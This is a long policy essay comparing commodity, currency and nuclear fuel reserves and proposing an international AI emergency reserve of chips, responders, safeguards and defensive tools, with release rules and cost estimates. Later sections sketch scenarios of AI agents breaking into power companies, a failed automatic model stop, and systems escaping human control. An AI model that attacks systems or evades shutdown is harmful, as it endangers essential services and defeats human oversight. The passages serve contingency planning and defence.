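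The Council owed £897 million, a third of it to banks and the rest to metal brokers. Its members included Britain, Japan and West Germany, and many lenders had assumed such governments would pay. A plan to sell the tin gradually through a new company failed in March 1986, when Indonesia and Thailand rejected it. The English courts then ruled that the Council was a separate legal entity and that its members were not liable for its debts. In December 1989 the governments paid £182.5 million without admitting liability, which Mallory puts at about 40 per cent of the creditors' claims. Miners lost more than the creditors did, as the tin price fell below £4,000 a tonne, Malaysia and Thailand lost 13,500 mining jobs in 1986, and Bolivia laid off more than 20,000 miners.

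Delegates from developing countries and UN trade officials argued that a proposed common fund for commodity agreements would have prevented the collapse, according to SUNS (1987). More money would certainly have delayed it, but the Council would have had to keep buying surplus tin as long as the price floor kept extra mines profitable. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) gives a better explanation, which is that such agreements survive only if they set realistic prices and control a high share of production. The members let the agreement expire in June 1989.

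### A large rice reserve that moves little rice

China, Japan, South Korea and ten members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) created the ASEAN Plus Three Emergency Rice Reserve (APTERR) under a 2011 agreement. They have earmarked 787,000 tonnes for it, according to The Star's *Asean plus Three strengthens rice reserves for potential climate crisis* (2025). China promised 300,000 tonnes, Japan 250,000, South Korea 150,000 and the ASEAN countries a combined 87,000. The treaty, ASEAN Plus Three (2011), describes this rice as "voluntarily designated", whereas oil importers in the IEA have to hold 90 days of net imports. In January 2025 the reserve also had 7,522 tonnes in warehouses in Laos, Myanmar and the Philippines, less than 1 per cent of the earmarked amount.

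Rice can leave the reserve by three routes:

- **Tier 1:** two countries sign a forward contract before any emergency, and the buyer pays the international market price when it takes delivery.
- **Tier 2:** countries without such a contract, or whose contract doesn't cover the shortage, agree on terms during the emergency.
- **Tier 3:** members donate rice, some of which is already stored in countries prone to disasters.

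Bernama, Malaysia's news agency, reports that nearly 50,000 tonnes of rice have reached more than five million people since 2011, or about 10 kilograms each. Most of it was donated, and South Korea had given 60 per cent of the donations by the time of a council meeting recorded by APTERR (2024). Not all of it went to emergencies, because ASEAN explains that members may use rice for poverty relief if no emergency occurs while it is in storage. Forward contracts remain rare. Japan and the Philippines extended theirs in October 2021, and a Japanese official told APTERR's council that he hoped other members would copy it.

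The reserve can release donated rice quickly. After an earthquake struck Myanmar on 28 March 2025, it approved a release on 5 April from 3,500 tonnes already stored in Yangon, according to Bernama. But the amounts are small. In December members pledged another 3,275 tonnes. The Star's *Asean mobilises emergency rice stock to support Myanmar earthquake victims* (2025) describes this as ensuring enough food for about 55 million people, which would be about 60 grams each.

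Members have drawn very little of the earmarked rice, even though there have been emergencies. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Philippines made a deal with Vietnam at an ASEAN summit to guarantee its food supply, securing 1.5 million tonnes of rice at a fixed price of $450 a tonne (The Jakarta Post's *ASEAN’s historic Marcos–Hung rice agreement* (2026)). This was almost twice the earmarked stock and 30 times what the reserve had released since 2011. At the same summit, ASEAN leaders proposed a new standby arrangement for food (CNA's *ASEAN mulls sharing fuel, food resources as fears of prolonged disruptions grow* (2026)). In November, the leaders of all the reserve's member countries called for more timely releases (EconoTimes' *ASEAN Plus Three Adopts Food, Energy and Maritime Trade Statements* (2026)).

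The call for faster releases suggests that the procedures are part of the problem, but the terms probably matter more. A country that pays the market price for rice under Tier 1 gets little that an ordinary trader couldn't offer, unless exporters stop selling. The entire ASEAN pledge, including the shares of the region's big exporters, Vietnam and Thailand, equals less than 6 per cent of the Philippine deal. A government facing a serious shortage therefore has good reason to approach Vietnam before the reserve.

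### A currency reserve that nobody has used

The Chiang Mai Initiative grew out of the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when investors pulled their money out of the region and several governments had to accept harsh conditions for loans from the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The rice reserve's 13 member countries, along with Hong Kong, promise to lend one another dollars through currency swaps. The borrower's central bank exchanges its own currency for dollars and later reverses the transaction. In 2010 the members combined a network of two-country swaps into a single arrangement, and in 2014 they doubled its size to $240 billion. Each central bank keeps the money it has pledged until the members approve a request.

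Nobody has ever borrowed from the combined arrangement, not even during the pandemic, according to AMRO (2026), the research office that supports it. A member can borrow only 40 per cent of its limit without an IMF programme, which usually involves conditions on matters such as government spending. The Philippine Star's *ASEAN+3 emergency financing facility takes effect* (2026) puts the Philippines' limit at $22.76 billion, so the part free of the IMF is

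0.4 × 22.76 ≈ $9.1 billion

which is exactly what the country has promised to contribute. The link to the IMF protects the lenders' money. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh, in *ASEAN’s elusive search for Financial Safety*, add that neither China nor Japan would have let the other supervise borrowers, so both accepted the IMF instead.

In the 2008 crisis the members still had only their two-country swaps, and only part of that money was available without an IMF programme. South Korea and Singapore turned to the US Federal Reserve, which offered each of them up to $30 billion with no IMF programme attached, and $60 billion each in 2020. Most ASEAN countries were not strong enough to get such an offer. Myanmar, for example, took emergency money directly from the IMF in 2020, although it belonged to the Chiang Mai arrangement.

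Members may also have been discouraged by fear of stigma, the damage a borrower suffers when others take its request for help as a sign of weakness. Suppose foreigners hold $200 billion of a country's shares and bonds. If news of a $5 billion emergency loan leads them to sell 3 per cent, $6 billion leaves the country, and it would have been better off not asking. Governments that expect this reaction wait until they are desperate. Investors then learn that only desperate governments ask, which makes the stigma worse. In Asia, borrowing from the IMF also carries a political stigma because people remember the 1997 crisis.

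AMRO attributes the lack of borrowing partly to the region's resilience and the availability of other help. Chandrasekhar and Ghosh mainly blame the link to the IMF, since a government that has to accept IMF conditions anyway may as well take a large loan from the IMF itself. The two explanations are compatible, because the link matters less to a country that can borrow from the Federal Reserve. Pandemic credit lines outside Asia also went unused, including one that the euro area's rescue fund opened in 2020 and another created by a Latin American reserve fund.

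Members have started to change the rules. A Rapid Financing Facility for shocks such as natural disasters and pandemics took effect on 11 November 2026, eighteen months after ministers approved it. Borrowers face no conditions after they receive the money. The Philippines could borrow up to about $4.6 billion, 20 per cent of its limit, without an IMF programme, or up to 50 per cent with one. Borrowing this way could carry less stigma, because needing a loan after a typhoon is weak evidence that a government manages its finances badly. Members are also discussing whether to pay into a common fund in advance, but in May they had not agreed how to run it.

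### The nuclear fuel bank

The IAEA owns a bank of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, Kazakhstan, enough to fuel one large reactor for about three years. Donors pledged $150 million to set up the bank and run it until about 2036. It began operating in December 2019, and the plant's operator says that nobody has requested any uranium since (The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*).

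The rules allow it only as a last resort. According to the IAEA, a country qualifies if:

- exceptional circumstances have interrupted the supply of uranium to one of its power plants;
- it can't get uranium from the market, another government or anywhere else;
- the IAEA's latest report found that it had not diverted declared nuclear material;
- the agency's board is not considering any problem with its safeguards, the inspections meant to detect diversion;
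- it has a comprehensive safeguards agreement that would cover the uranium.

The IAEA's director general decides whether a request meets these criteria. The country must pay the full cost of restocking the bank and may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it on without the agency's permission.

These rules avoid some of the problems of the other reserves. Because the buyer pays to replace the uranium, one request doesn't permanently deplete the bank, and nobody has a financial reason to use it instead of the market. One official can also decide faster than a council whose members can veto a release. But a country in a dispute over its safeguards can't use the bank, and such a country may be the most worried about losing its supplier. A buyer also needs a manufacturer willing to turn the uranium into fuel for its reactor.

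The bank can be useful even if no country ever draws on it. Plants that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, so other countries would like as few governments as possible to build them. A government that knows it can get fuel in a crisis has less need for its own plant, though the IAEA stresses that the bank doesn't affect any country's right to build one. The bank can also weaken a supplier's threat to cut off a country's fuel. If a cutoff would no longer shut down the country's reactor, the supplier would lose a customer and gain little influence, so it might never make the threat, and the uranium would stay unused in Kazakhstan.

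### Reassurance or irrelevance

A reserve that works this way releases nothing, and neither does one that nobody wants. How much its lack of use reveals depends on how often it should have been needed. Suppose that a useful fuel bank would receive a valid request once in 50 years. The chance of six years without one would be

0.98^6 ≈ 89%

so its record so far is almost no evidence either way. If a useful currency reserve would lend once every eight years, the chance that it would not lend in 16 years would be (7/8)^16, or about 12 per cent. These rates are guesses, but they show why the Chiang Mai record is the more worrying one.

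Other evidence can separate the two explanations better:

| What to examine | If the reserve reassures | If it is irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Members in an emergency | They manage without similar help, or use the reserve | They get similar help elsewhere |
| Members in ordinary times | They hold smaller stocks of their own, or drop plans to make the product | They take the same precautions as before |
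| Markets, when the reserve opens or grows | Prices or currencies become steadier | They barely react |
| Suppliers | They make fewer threats, or buyers resist them | Their threats work as well as before |

The Federal Reserve's offer of dollars to South Korea in 2008 reassured traders before the country had borrowed anything. The day after the announcement, the won had its biggest one-day gain in about a decade. Traders knew that the Federal Reserve could create dollars and had just agreed to supply them. Singapore had its own $30 billion offer in that crisis and never used it.

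The Chiang Mai arrangement does poorly on the first row of the table, because members under strain got dollars elsewhere. It also seems to do poorly on the second, though the evidence is weaker. Emerging economies now hold nearly two thirds of the world's currency reserves, according to AMRO, which suggests that they still prefer to insure themselves. AMRO's *Regional Resilience* (2026) records 16 rehearsals of the arrangement's procedures. Rehearsals can show that officials know how to send the money, but not that a government would ask for it. The new facility offers a fairer test, because a member hit by a disaster can now borrow without the conditions that critics blame for keeping members away. If that member goes to the IMF's emergency fund again, the conditions were probably not the main obstacle.

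The most useful evidence about the fuel bank would be a government that gave up plans for an enrichment plant and could show that the bank had influenced the decision. The United Arab Emirates, one of the donors, is not an example, because it renounced enrichment in a 2009 agreement with the United States, a year before the IAEA's board approved the bank. A supplier's threat to an eligible country would also be informative. If the country refused to give in because it could count on the uranium in Kazakhstan, the bank would have worked without shipping any.

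## What an AI reserve would hold and who could release it

Governments have left Asia's rice and currency reserves largely unused, partly because they could get better terms elsewhere. They would also ignore an AI reserve if it held only what they could rent or hire within a day. But in an AI emergency, a government might need thousands of chips at once, or people who can work out why a model attacked somebody, and both are hard to find at short notice.

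No government has built a reserve for this purpose. The closest equivalents are an American plan for emergency computing, a European pool of cybersecurity specialists, and programmes that give defenders a new AI model before attackers can use it.

### The American plan for emergency computing

In March 2020 the White House, companies and universities formed the COVID-19 High Performance Computing Consortium, which gave researchers time on supercomputers and cloud services. By October 2021 it had 43 members from many countries and more than 600 petaflops of computing power, or 6 × 10^17 operations a second, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021). Supercomputers are normally rated on high-precision arithmetic, and about 9,000 H100 chips could match that figure on paper. By then the consortium had reviewed more than 180 proposals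 and supported over 100 projects, which studied how the virus spread, looked for drugs and planned deliveries of medical supplies.

The consortium had working procedures within a week, largely because it borrowed the US National Science Foundation's system for reviewing proposals. But improvising added to the staff's workload and delayed other research that needed the same machines. The consortium also had no formal agreements on intellectual property, so it could support only research that scientists would publish, and could do less for companies developing treatments. The Council judges the consortium a success, but federal agencies helped to run it, and counting its projects doesn't show whether they shortened the pandemic.

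The Council's 2021 blueprint proposed a permanent version, modelled partly on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, whose airlines fly their planes as usual but promise them to the military in a crisis. A programme office would sign agreements in advance, write criteria for opening and closing the reserve, and hold at least one exercise a year. The office could also ask a separate federal body to open the reserve in an emergency that the criteria did not cover.

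The office and the software to connect the machines would each cost about $2 million a year. The main expense is capacity, for which the blueprint estimates that agencies would need to spend an extra 20 per cent on computing. Under one option, the owners of federally funded machines would use the extra capacity in normal times and in return hand over a much larger share of their systems in an emergency.

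The blueprint's next steps were an interagency group and some community events, and the reserve does not appear to have opened since. Its request for ideas had drawn only seven responses. One came from the computer maker Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which argued that owners should not be able to refuse when their machines match a need. It also warned that an emergency could disable the reserve's own computers, which is a serious risk in a cyberattack.

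### Europe's pool of cyber specialists

The EU Cybersecurity Reserve consists of contracts with vetted private companies that help public authorities deal with serious cyberattacks. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, runs it with €36 million, according to the European Commission's *ENISA to operate the EU Cybersecurity Reserve* (2025). In an ENISA outline (2025), the scheme lasts until 2027, with a possible extension.

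The EU law behind this reserve contains an unusually complete release rule. National cyber authorities, the EU's own response team and certain associated countries may ask for help. They must already be doing what they can to limit the damage, and must explain what help they want and how they would use it. Member states and EU bodies get an answer within 48 hours. If several requests arrive together, officials compare the severity of the incidents, the importance of the victims, the risk that the attack will spread and the applicants' own efforts. If requests rank equally, member states get priority. Recipients must report on the results within two months of the help ending.

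The law lets authorities convert specialists' unused time into preventive work, since that time can't be stored. DCOD's *Rapport annuel consolidé 2025 de l'ENISA* (2026) counts 145 services in 2025, including 23 exercises and 75 tests in which specialists tried to break into a client's systems. Only 16 services used incident-response contracts. The reserve started in August 2025, so the total may include services from ENISA's earlier support programme.

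It is hard to tell how well the emergency side works, because ENISA told Agence Europe that it could not reveal the services or their users (Agence Europe's *European Commission calls on EU Council to authorise support for Ukraine*). Ukraine gained access to the reserve in June 2026 (Help Net Security's *Ukraine can now tap EU cyber support during major attacks*, 2026). That year's Cyber Europe exercise was the first in its series in which participants practised activating the reserve (Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*).

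Responding within 48 hours doesn't help if nobody reports the attack. EU auditors concluded in September 2026 that poor information-sharing undermines the whole system, and that a planned alert system was not yet running (Eunews' *Cybersecurity* (2026)). A year earlier, criminals attacked a supplier to the aviation industry and disrupted airports in London, Brussels, Berlin and Dublin. None of the affected member states told ENISA or the other members. 24 Chasa's *Одитори* reports that no member has reported a "large-scale" incident since 2016, although the official definition can cover an attack on only two members.

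The reserve can also respond to "significant" incidents, so the missing reports don't prevent its use. However, EuRepoC's *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* finds that individual operations often stayed below the large-scale threshold but together strained the system. A trigger based on individual incidents would not account for this combined strain.

### A head start for defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits. In February OpenAI had started a similar scheme for vetted security specialists.

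Early access gives defenders time to repair their systems before attackers have an equally capable model. It works only if defenders can repair flaws as fast as the model finds them. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it said more than 99 per cent of the flaws its model had found were still unpatched. A small hospital or water company may also have nobody who can use such a model, so it would have to depend on its software suppliers to do the work.

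If a reserve consists only of access to a model, a government with power over that access can cut it off. *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) describes how the United States used export controls in June to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 model for domestic security reasons, which also cut off American allies. Countries that relied on a foreign model for emergency defence would want a copy, or a good enough substitute, on computers they controlled.

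### No detailed plan for an international reserve

Nobody appears to have published a developed proposal for an international emergency compute reserve, though several schemes sound similar. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calls California's planned CalCompute a "public AI compute reserve", but CalCompute is meant to provide ordinary public access to computing. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) proposes that countries outside the United States and China pool resources to build frontier models of their own. Aethir's *Beyond the Chip* does call for strategic reserves, but it is a marketing post from a company that sells cloud computing.

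A company called National Compute is building something closer to what a reserve would need. It pools computing capacity from several providers and has 750 megawatts allocated so far, according to a Politico report relayed in Antena 3's *O companie nouă donează Casei Albe 100 de milioane de dolari*. It planned to donate $100 million in computing credits to a US government science programme. Its network could make it easier to find chips in an emergency, but the report mentions no right to take them from other customers.

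Work on crisis procedures is more developed. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski et al., 2026), from the think tank Chatham House, examines how a crisis could lead governments to coordinate. It suggests drafting emergency agreements now and leaving disputes over enforcement and burden-sharing until governments decide whether to bring the agreements into force. It also suggests extending existing arrangements, such as those of the Financial Stability Board, to shocks caused by AI. These plans would help officials work together, but burden-sharing would have to be settled before a reserve could be set up, because someone has to supply its chips.

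### What could go into it

The main candidates differ a lot in how well they keep:

| Contents | Can it be stored? | How fast it ages | Who would receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, at high cost if they stand idle | Over several years | Authorities running defensive tools, and safety researchers |
| Evaluators and incident responders | Only as promised working time | Within months, without practice | Victims of an attack, and developers investigating a model |
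| Tested safeguards | Yes, as software and instructions | With each new model or method of attack | Developers, and companies that host models |
| Defensive tools | Yes | Within months | Operators of essential services, and software suppliers |
| Money for safety research | Yes | Slowly, through inflation | Mainly independent researchers |

Chips need a building with power, cooling and fast connections, so a reserve would hold working data-centre capacity. During a cyberattack, responders could use it to run AI models that search logs for signs of intruders and check software for flaws. During a long pause, researchers could use it to study existing models. Large cloud companies typically write off their servers over five or six years, which is a rough guide to how long the equipment stays useful.

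Skilled people would probably be the scarcest part of a reserve. A conventional security team can remove an AI agent that has broken into a bank's network, but finding out why it broke in, and whether other copies of it will do the same, requires people who know how to test models. Many of them work for frontier developers, so the best outside help for one company may work for a rival. Lawyers would have to settle confidentiality terms before an incident, and joint exercises would keep the teams in practice.

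Safeguards include procedures for cutting a model off from the internet and filters that block dangerous requests. A filter that works on one model may fail on the next, so each filter would need a record of which models it had passed tests with and when. The cutoff procedures also need rehearsal. In September 2026, OpenAI's automatic stop failed even though its monitoring worked.

Defensive tools age fastest. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, put the doubling time of AI's cybersecurity capabilities at five months. At that rate, a tool that sat unused for a year would face attackers with

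2^(12/5) ≈ 5.3

times the capability it was built to resist. The operators of essential services should therefore use the tools every day and update them, as hospitals rotate masks. The reserve would hold the right to extra copies and the computing power to run them.

Money keeps its value better than the other things a reserve could hold, but it can't be used to hire experienced researchers within a week. It would be most useful at the start of a long pause, when staff whose capabilities work had stopped might be free to move to other work. A fund under independent trustees is safer than a company's promise to spend the money later.

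### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged to set aside 20 per cent of the compute it had secured to date for use over the next four years by a new "superalignment" team. The team would look for ways to control AI much smarter than people.

OpenAI dissolved the team after less than a year. Co-leader Jan Leike resigned in May 2024 and wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed former employees and others familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team never came close to receiving 20 per cent.

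Outsiders couldn't check how far OpenAI had fallen short of its pledge, and the wording would have made this difficult even with good records. The phrase "secured to date" fixed the amount in 2023, while the company kept buying chips. If its compute doubled every year, a constant allocation that started at 20 per cent of the company's compute would fall to 10 per cent after one year and 2.5 per cent after three. If the pledge meant a single total spread evenly over four years, the allocation would have started at 5 per cent.

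The failure is only one case, and the evidence comes mostly from people who had left the company or would not give their names. It is still a realistic warning because the company that made the promise also decided each request for chips and had profitable uses for them. A better earmark would specify a number of chips or a share of current capacity, let someone outside the company demand their release, and set a penalty for refusing. The verified disclosures that Larsen and Dean propose would show whether the company had kept its promise.

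### Idle chips or promised chips

Suppose that a reserve needs 10,000 chips and that each rents for $2 an hour. Keeping them idle would cost

10,000 × $2 × 8,760 hours ≈ $175 million a year

in lost rent. A right to call on 5 per cent of a 200,000-chip fleet secures the same number, and the owner can use the chips until the call comes.

The owner would still want payment. A retainer of 10 per cent of the rent would cost the reserve $17.5 million a year. Suppose the reserve also needed all 10,000 chips for 30 days once every two years, and paid double rent for them to compensate the owner's other customers. Each call would cost $28.8 million, bringing the average total to about $32 million a year, less than a fifth of the cost of idle chips. The retainer is a guess, but the promise would be much cheaper than idle chips even if the retainer were three times as large.

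Two dollars an hour per chip may be too low for 2026. An employee of a computing vendor writes in TechRadar's *The UK's AI strategy is missing one crucial piece* that rents for Nvidia's newest chips rose by nearly half over two months earlier in the year. At $3 an hour, the idle chips would cost $263 million a year. CoreWeave, a large provider, also lengthened its minimum contracts from one year to three, so a government might be unable to rent chips for just a few weeks.

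The same article describes a start-up that had signed a contract for chips, only for the supplier to tell it at the last minute to wait three months because a bigger customer had offered three times the price. In an emergency, other users may bid even more. The penalty for breaking a reserve contract would have to exceed what the owner could gain by accepting a higher bid, and a government might need legal power to take over the machines.

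A reserve could draw on chips that already stand idle, but many of them would be unavailable, or scattered in small groups, when it needed them. TechRadar cites an analysis of about 23,000 cloud clusters whose graphics chips were busy only 5 per cent of the time on average. Larsen and Dean put idle compute at 7 per cent in their made-up example of a frontier developer, or 14,000 chips in a fleet of 200,000. That 7 per cent includes spares for broken machines, chips lost to downtime, and new racks that nobody has started using.

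A small stock of idle chips could cover the first hours, letting responders start work while the owners of the promised chips moved their customers off them. Keeping 500 chips idle would cost about $8.8 million a year at $2 per chip per hour. Fist and colleagues think preparations for automated AI research should cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the danger never appears. Trained responders and well-used defensive tools easily meet that test, but ten thousand idle chips don't.

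### Keeping the reserve from training a dangerous model

Chips that can defend against a dangerous model can often train one too. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in AI training. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 of them would deliver

10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.6 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 10^25 FLOP

in 30 days. That is ten times the MIRI draft's training ceiling, which the reserve would pass in about three days. It is only about 1 per cent of the compute in a 2026 frontier model. But someone could start from a published or stolen model and improve it, and the reserve would reach the draft's limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, in seven hours. Checking its use once a week would be far too slow.

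The managers could allow only approved programs to run, record every job, and give each user a key that expires. They could also divide the chips into groups with slow connections between them, since chips exchange a lot of data during large training runs. A group of 500 chips would need almost six days to reach 10^23 FLOP. Better methods for training over slow connections would weaken this protection, so it can't replace monitoring.

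In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers proposed a ten-year "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models. They would instead make "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are impractical for training. Wesley Holliday, one of the researchers, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that designers could restrict inference-only chips to approved models.

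Such chips would suit a reserve for cyberdefence, where responders mostly need to run existing tools. They would be less useful to safety researchers who have to retrain a model to study it. Some designs build a particular model permanently into the chip, so a reserve of them would become outdated when that model did. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* notes that the rapid turnover of frontier models makes these designs less attractive.

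### A possible release rule

A workable rule could combine the EU's conditions for applicants with the oil agreement's practice of going ahead unless members object. It would also need a faster procedure than either, because AI agents can act within minutes.

| Part of the rule | Small release | Large release |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Up to 1,000 chips and ten response teams, for 72 hours | Anything more, for 30 days at a time |
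| Who may ask | A national authority, an essential service under attack, or a developer that has lost control of a model | A national authority, or the duty officer |
| Who decides | A duty officer | A board of member governments; the release proceeds unless a majority objects |
| Deadline | Two hours | 48 hours |
| Permitted uses | Investigation, approved defensive tools and restoring services | The same, plus safety research that the board names |
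| Refilling | Chips return to their owners; the common fund pays for their use | The same, but a developer found responsible repays the fund |

Neither route would allow anyone to train a more capable model. Users would have to show that they were taking reasonable steps themselves, though an essential service under attack could supply the evidence later. An official whose country or employer had caused the incident would not take part in the decision. The board would publish an account within two months, leaving out details that could help attackers.

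Eligibility has to be narrow because demand for ordinary computing is very high. TechRadar reports that when the British government offered computing power to start-ups, more than 200 applicants asked for over 67 million chip-hours in three months. A reserve of 10,000 chips would provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days.

### An attack that spreads

Suppose AI agents break into a power company and the number of victims doubles every six hours. Over the EU's 48-hour limit, that number would double eight times, from one to 256. If the decision took two hours, it would grow by only about a quarter before help was sent.

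The duty officer releases 1,000 chips and ten teams. If each team can handle one victim at a time, all ten are busy after about 20 hours. Even a reserve of 40 teams would have none free after 32 hours. Defensive tools are more useful by then, because thousands of organisations can install them at once and the chips can analyse the data the tools send back. The teams would do better to study the first few break-ins and improve the tools than to visit every victim.

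The rule fails if the power company keeps quiet, as the countries affected by the airport attack did. Letting victims apply directly helps, because they don't have to wait for a government to declare an emergency. The reserve's own data centres could also be affected, so its members should spread the chips across several owners and countries and keep a way to reach the duty officer without the internet.

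### A false alarm

In July 2024 a faulty CrowdStrike update, not an attack, disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. According to Nautilus, failures in banking, air traffic control and other networks in late 2026 again made people fear attacks by AI.

An officer who released 1,000 chips for 72 hours after such a failure would use 72,000 chip-hours, worth $144,000 at $2 each. The response teams might bring the total cost to $500,000. If an early response to a real attack would save $50 million, a release is worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 per cent. A pause costs far more, so its trigger should require stronger evidence. Opening the reserve should therefore not start a pause automatically. If it did, a company might avoid asking for help so it could keep training.

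Frequent false alarms would still annoy the customers who lost their chips. The 72-hour limit makes a mistaken release easy to end, and the owners' compensation should cover unnecessary releases too. Keeping applicants' names confidential for the first few days would reduce the stigma of applying.

### A member that breaks a pause

If one member secretly resumes training, the others might want to use the reserve's chips to catch up. Allowing this would help restart the race, so the ban on training has to apply even then. The board could instead send evaluators to examine the evidence, and use the chips to prepare defences against whatever the offender might build.

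The offender would lose its vote and its right to call on other countries' chips. This is a weak penalty for a country that expects a decisive advantage, so it could support an agreement's other penalties but not replace them. If an attack on the offender is likely to spread, the other countries should still help contain it, as vaccine donors help contain outbreaks.

A country could also withhold the chips it had promised. If one country supplied 40 per cent of the reserve, as the United States did in the 2026 oil release, the members would need promises of about 16,700 chips to still have 10,000 if that country withheld its share. If five countries contributed equally, promises of 12,500 would be enough to cover the loss of any one of them.

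### Chips that a pause sets free

A pause makes a reserve easier to fill. In Larsen and Dean's example, capabilities research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a developer's compute. In a fleet of 200,000 chips, that frees 90,000, and a reserve of 10,000 would take one ninth of them. If the developer had no permitted use for those chips, it would give up little income by reserving them and could accept a smaller retainer. Committing freed chips to a reserve would also keep researchers from quietly moving them to other models, as OpenAI researchers did in August 2026.

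Research chips are a good source even before a pause. Engineers regularly save the state of training runs, so they can stop one and resume it later, whereas customers notice at once if their service disappears. A contract could therefore require the developer to hand over chips from capabilities research first. If 64 per cent of the fleet were used for this research, a full call would take about 8 per cent of those chips.

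But the reserve can't depend on a pause, because an attack may come before one begins, and when the pause ends the owners will want their chips back for the next round of training. The promises would have to last for a fixed period regardless of the pause. The chips also remain part of the overhang. Supporters of the hardwired pause would phase out chips that can train frontier models, though they suggest in Mint that internationally governed scientific "preserves" might keep some.

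### Would a reserve encourage risk-taking?

People who expect help after an accident may take less care to avoid one, a problem economists call moral hazard. A hospital might spend less on security if it counted on free responders. A developer might release a model sooner, or a government might end a pause early, because the reserve made the danger seem manageable.

Suppose that the reserve reduces the damage from an average incident by 30 per cent. It would still reduce total damage unless it made incidents more than

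1 / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 1.43

times as frequent. Nobody has measured this effect for AI. It is probably weaker for developers than for potential victims, because a cyberattack mostly harms other people, and a developer that ignores those losses today has little more to ignore once a reserve exists. Hospitals and power companies bear more of their own losses, so free help could change their behaviour more.

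The EU's rules address this problem by requiring applicants to act first. Its separate disaster reserve, rescEU, holds firefighting planes and medical supplies and is a last resort when national resources and those pledged in advance fall short (European Court of Auditors, 2026). An AI reserve could also charge developers an annual fee, with higher fees for those with worse incident records. Requiring the developer responsible for an incident to pay for refilling the reserve would also reduce the problem, but it might make companies hesitate to ask for help. A discount for reporting incidents promptly could offset this.

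Governments are harder to restrain, because no fee would stop a president from citing the reserve as a reason to resume training. Responders and spare chips can limit some cyberattacks, but they may do nothing against a system that has escaped human control and is more capable than the reserve's tools. The parties to a pause should therefore count the reserve only when they assess how well society could cope with misuse of existing models, not as evidence that a more powerful model is safe to train.
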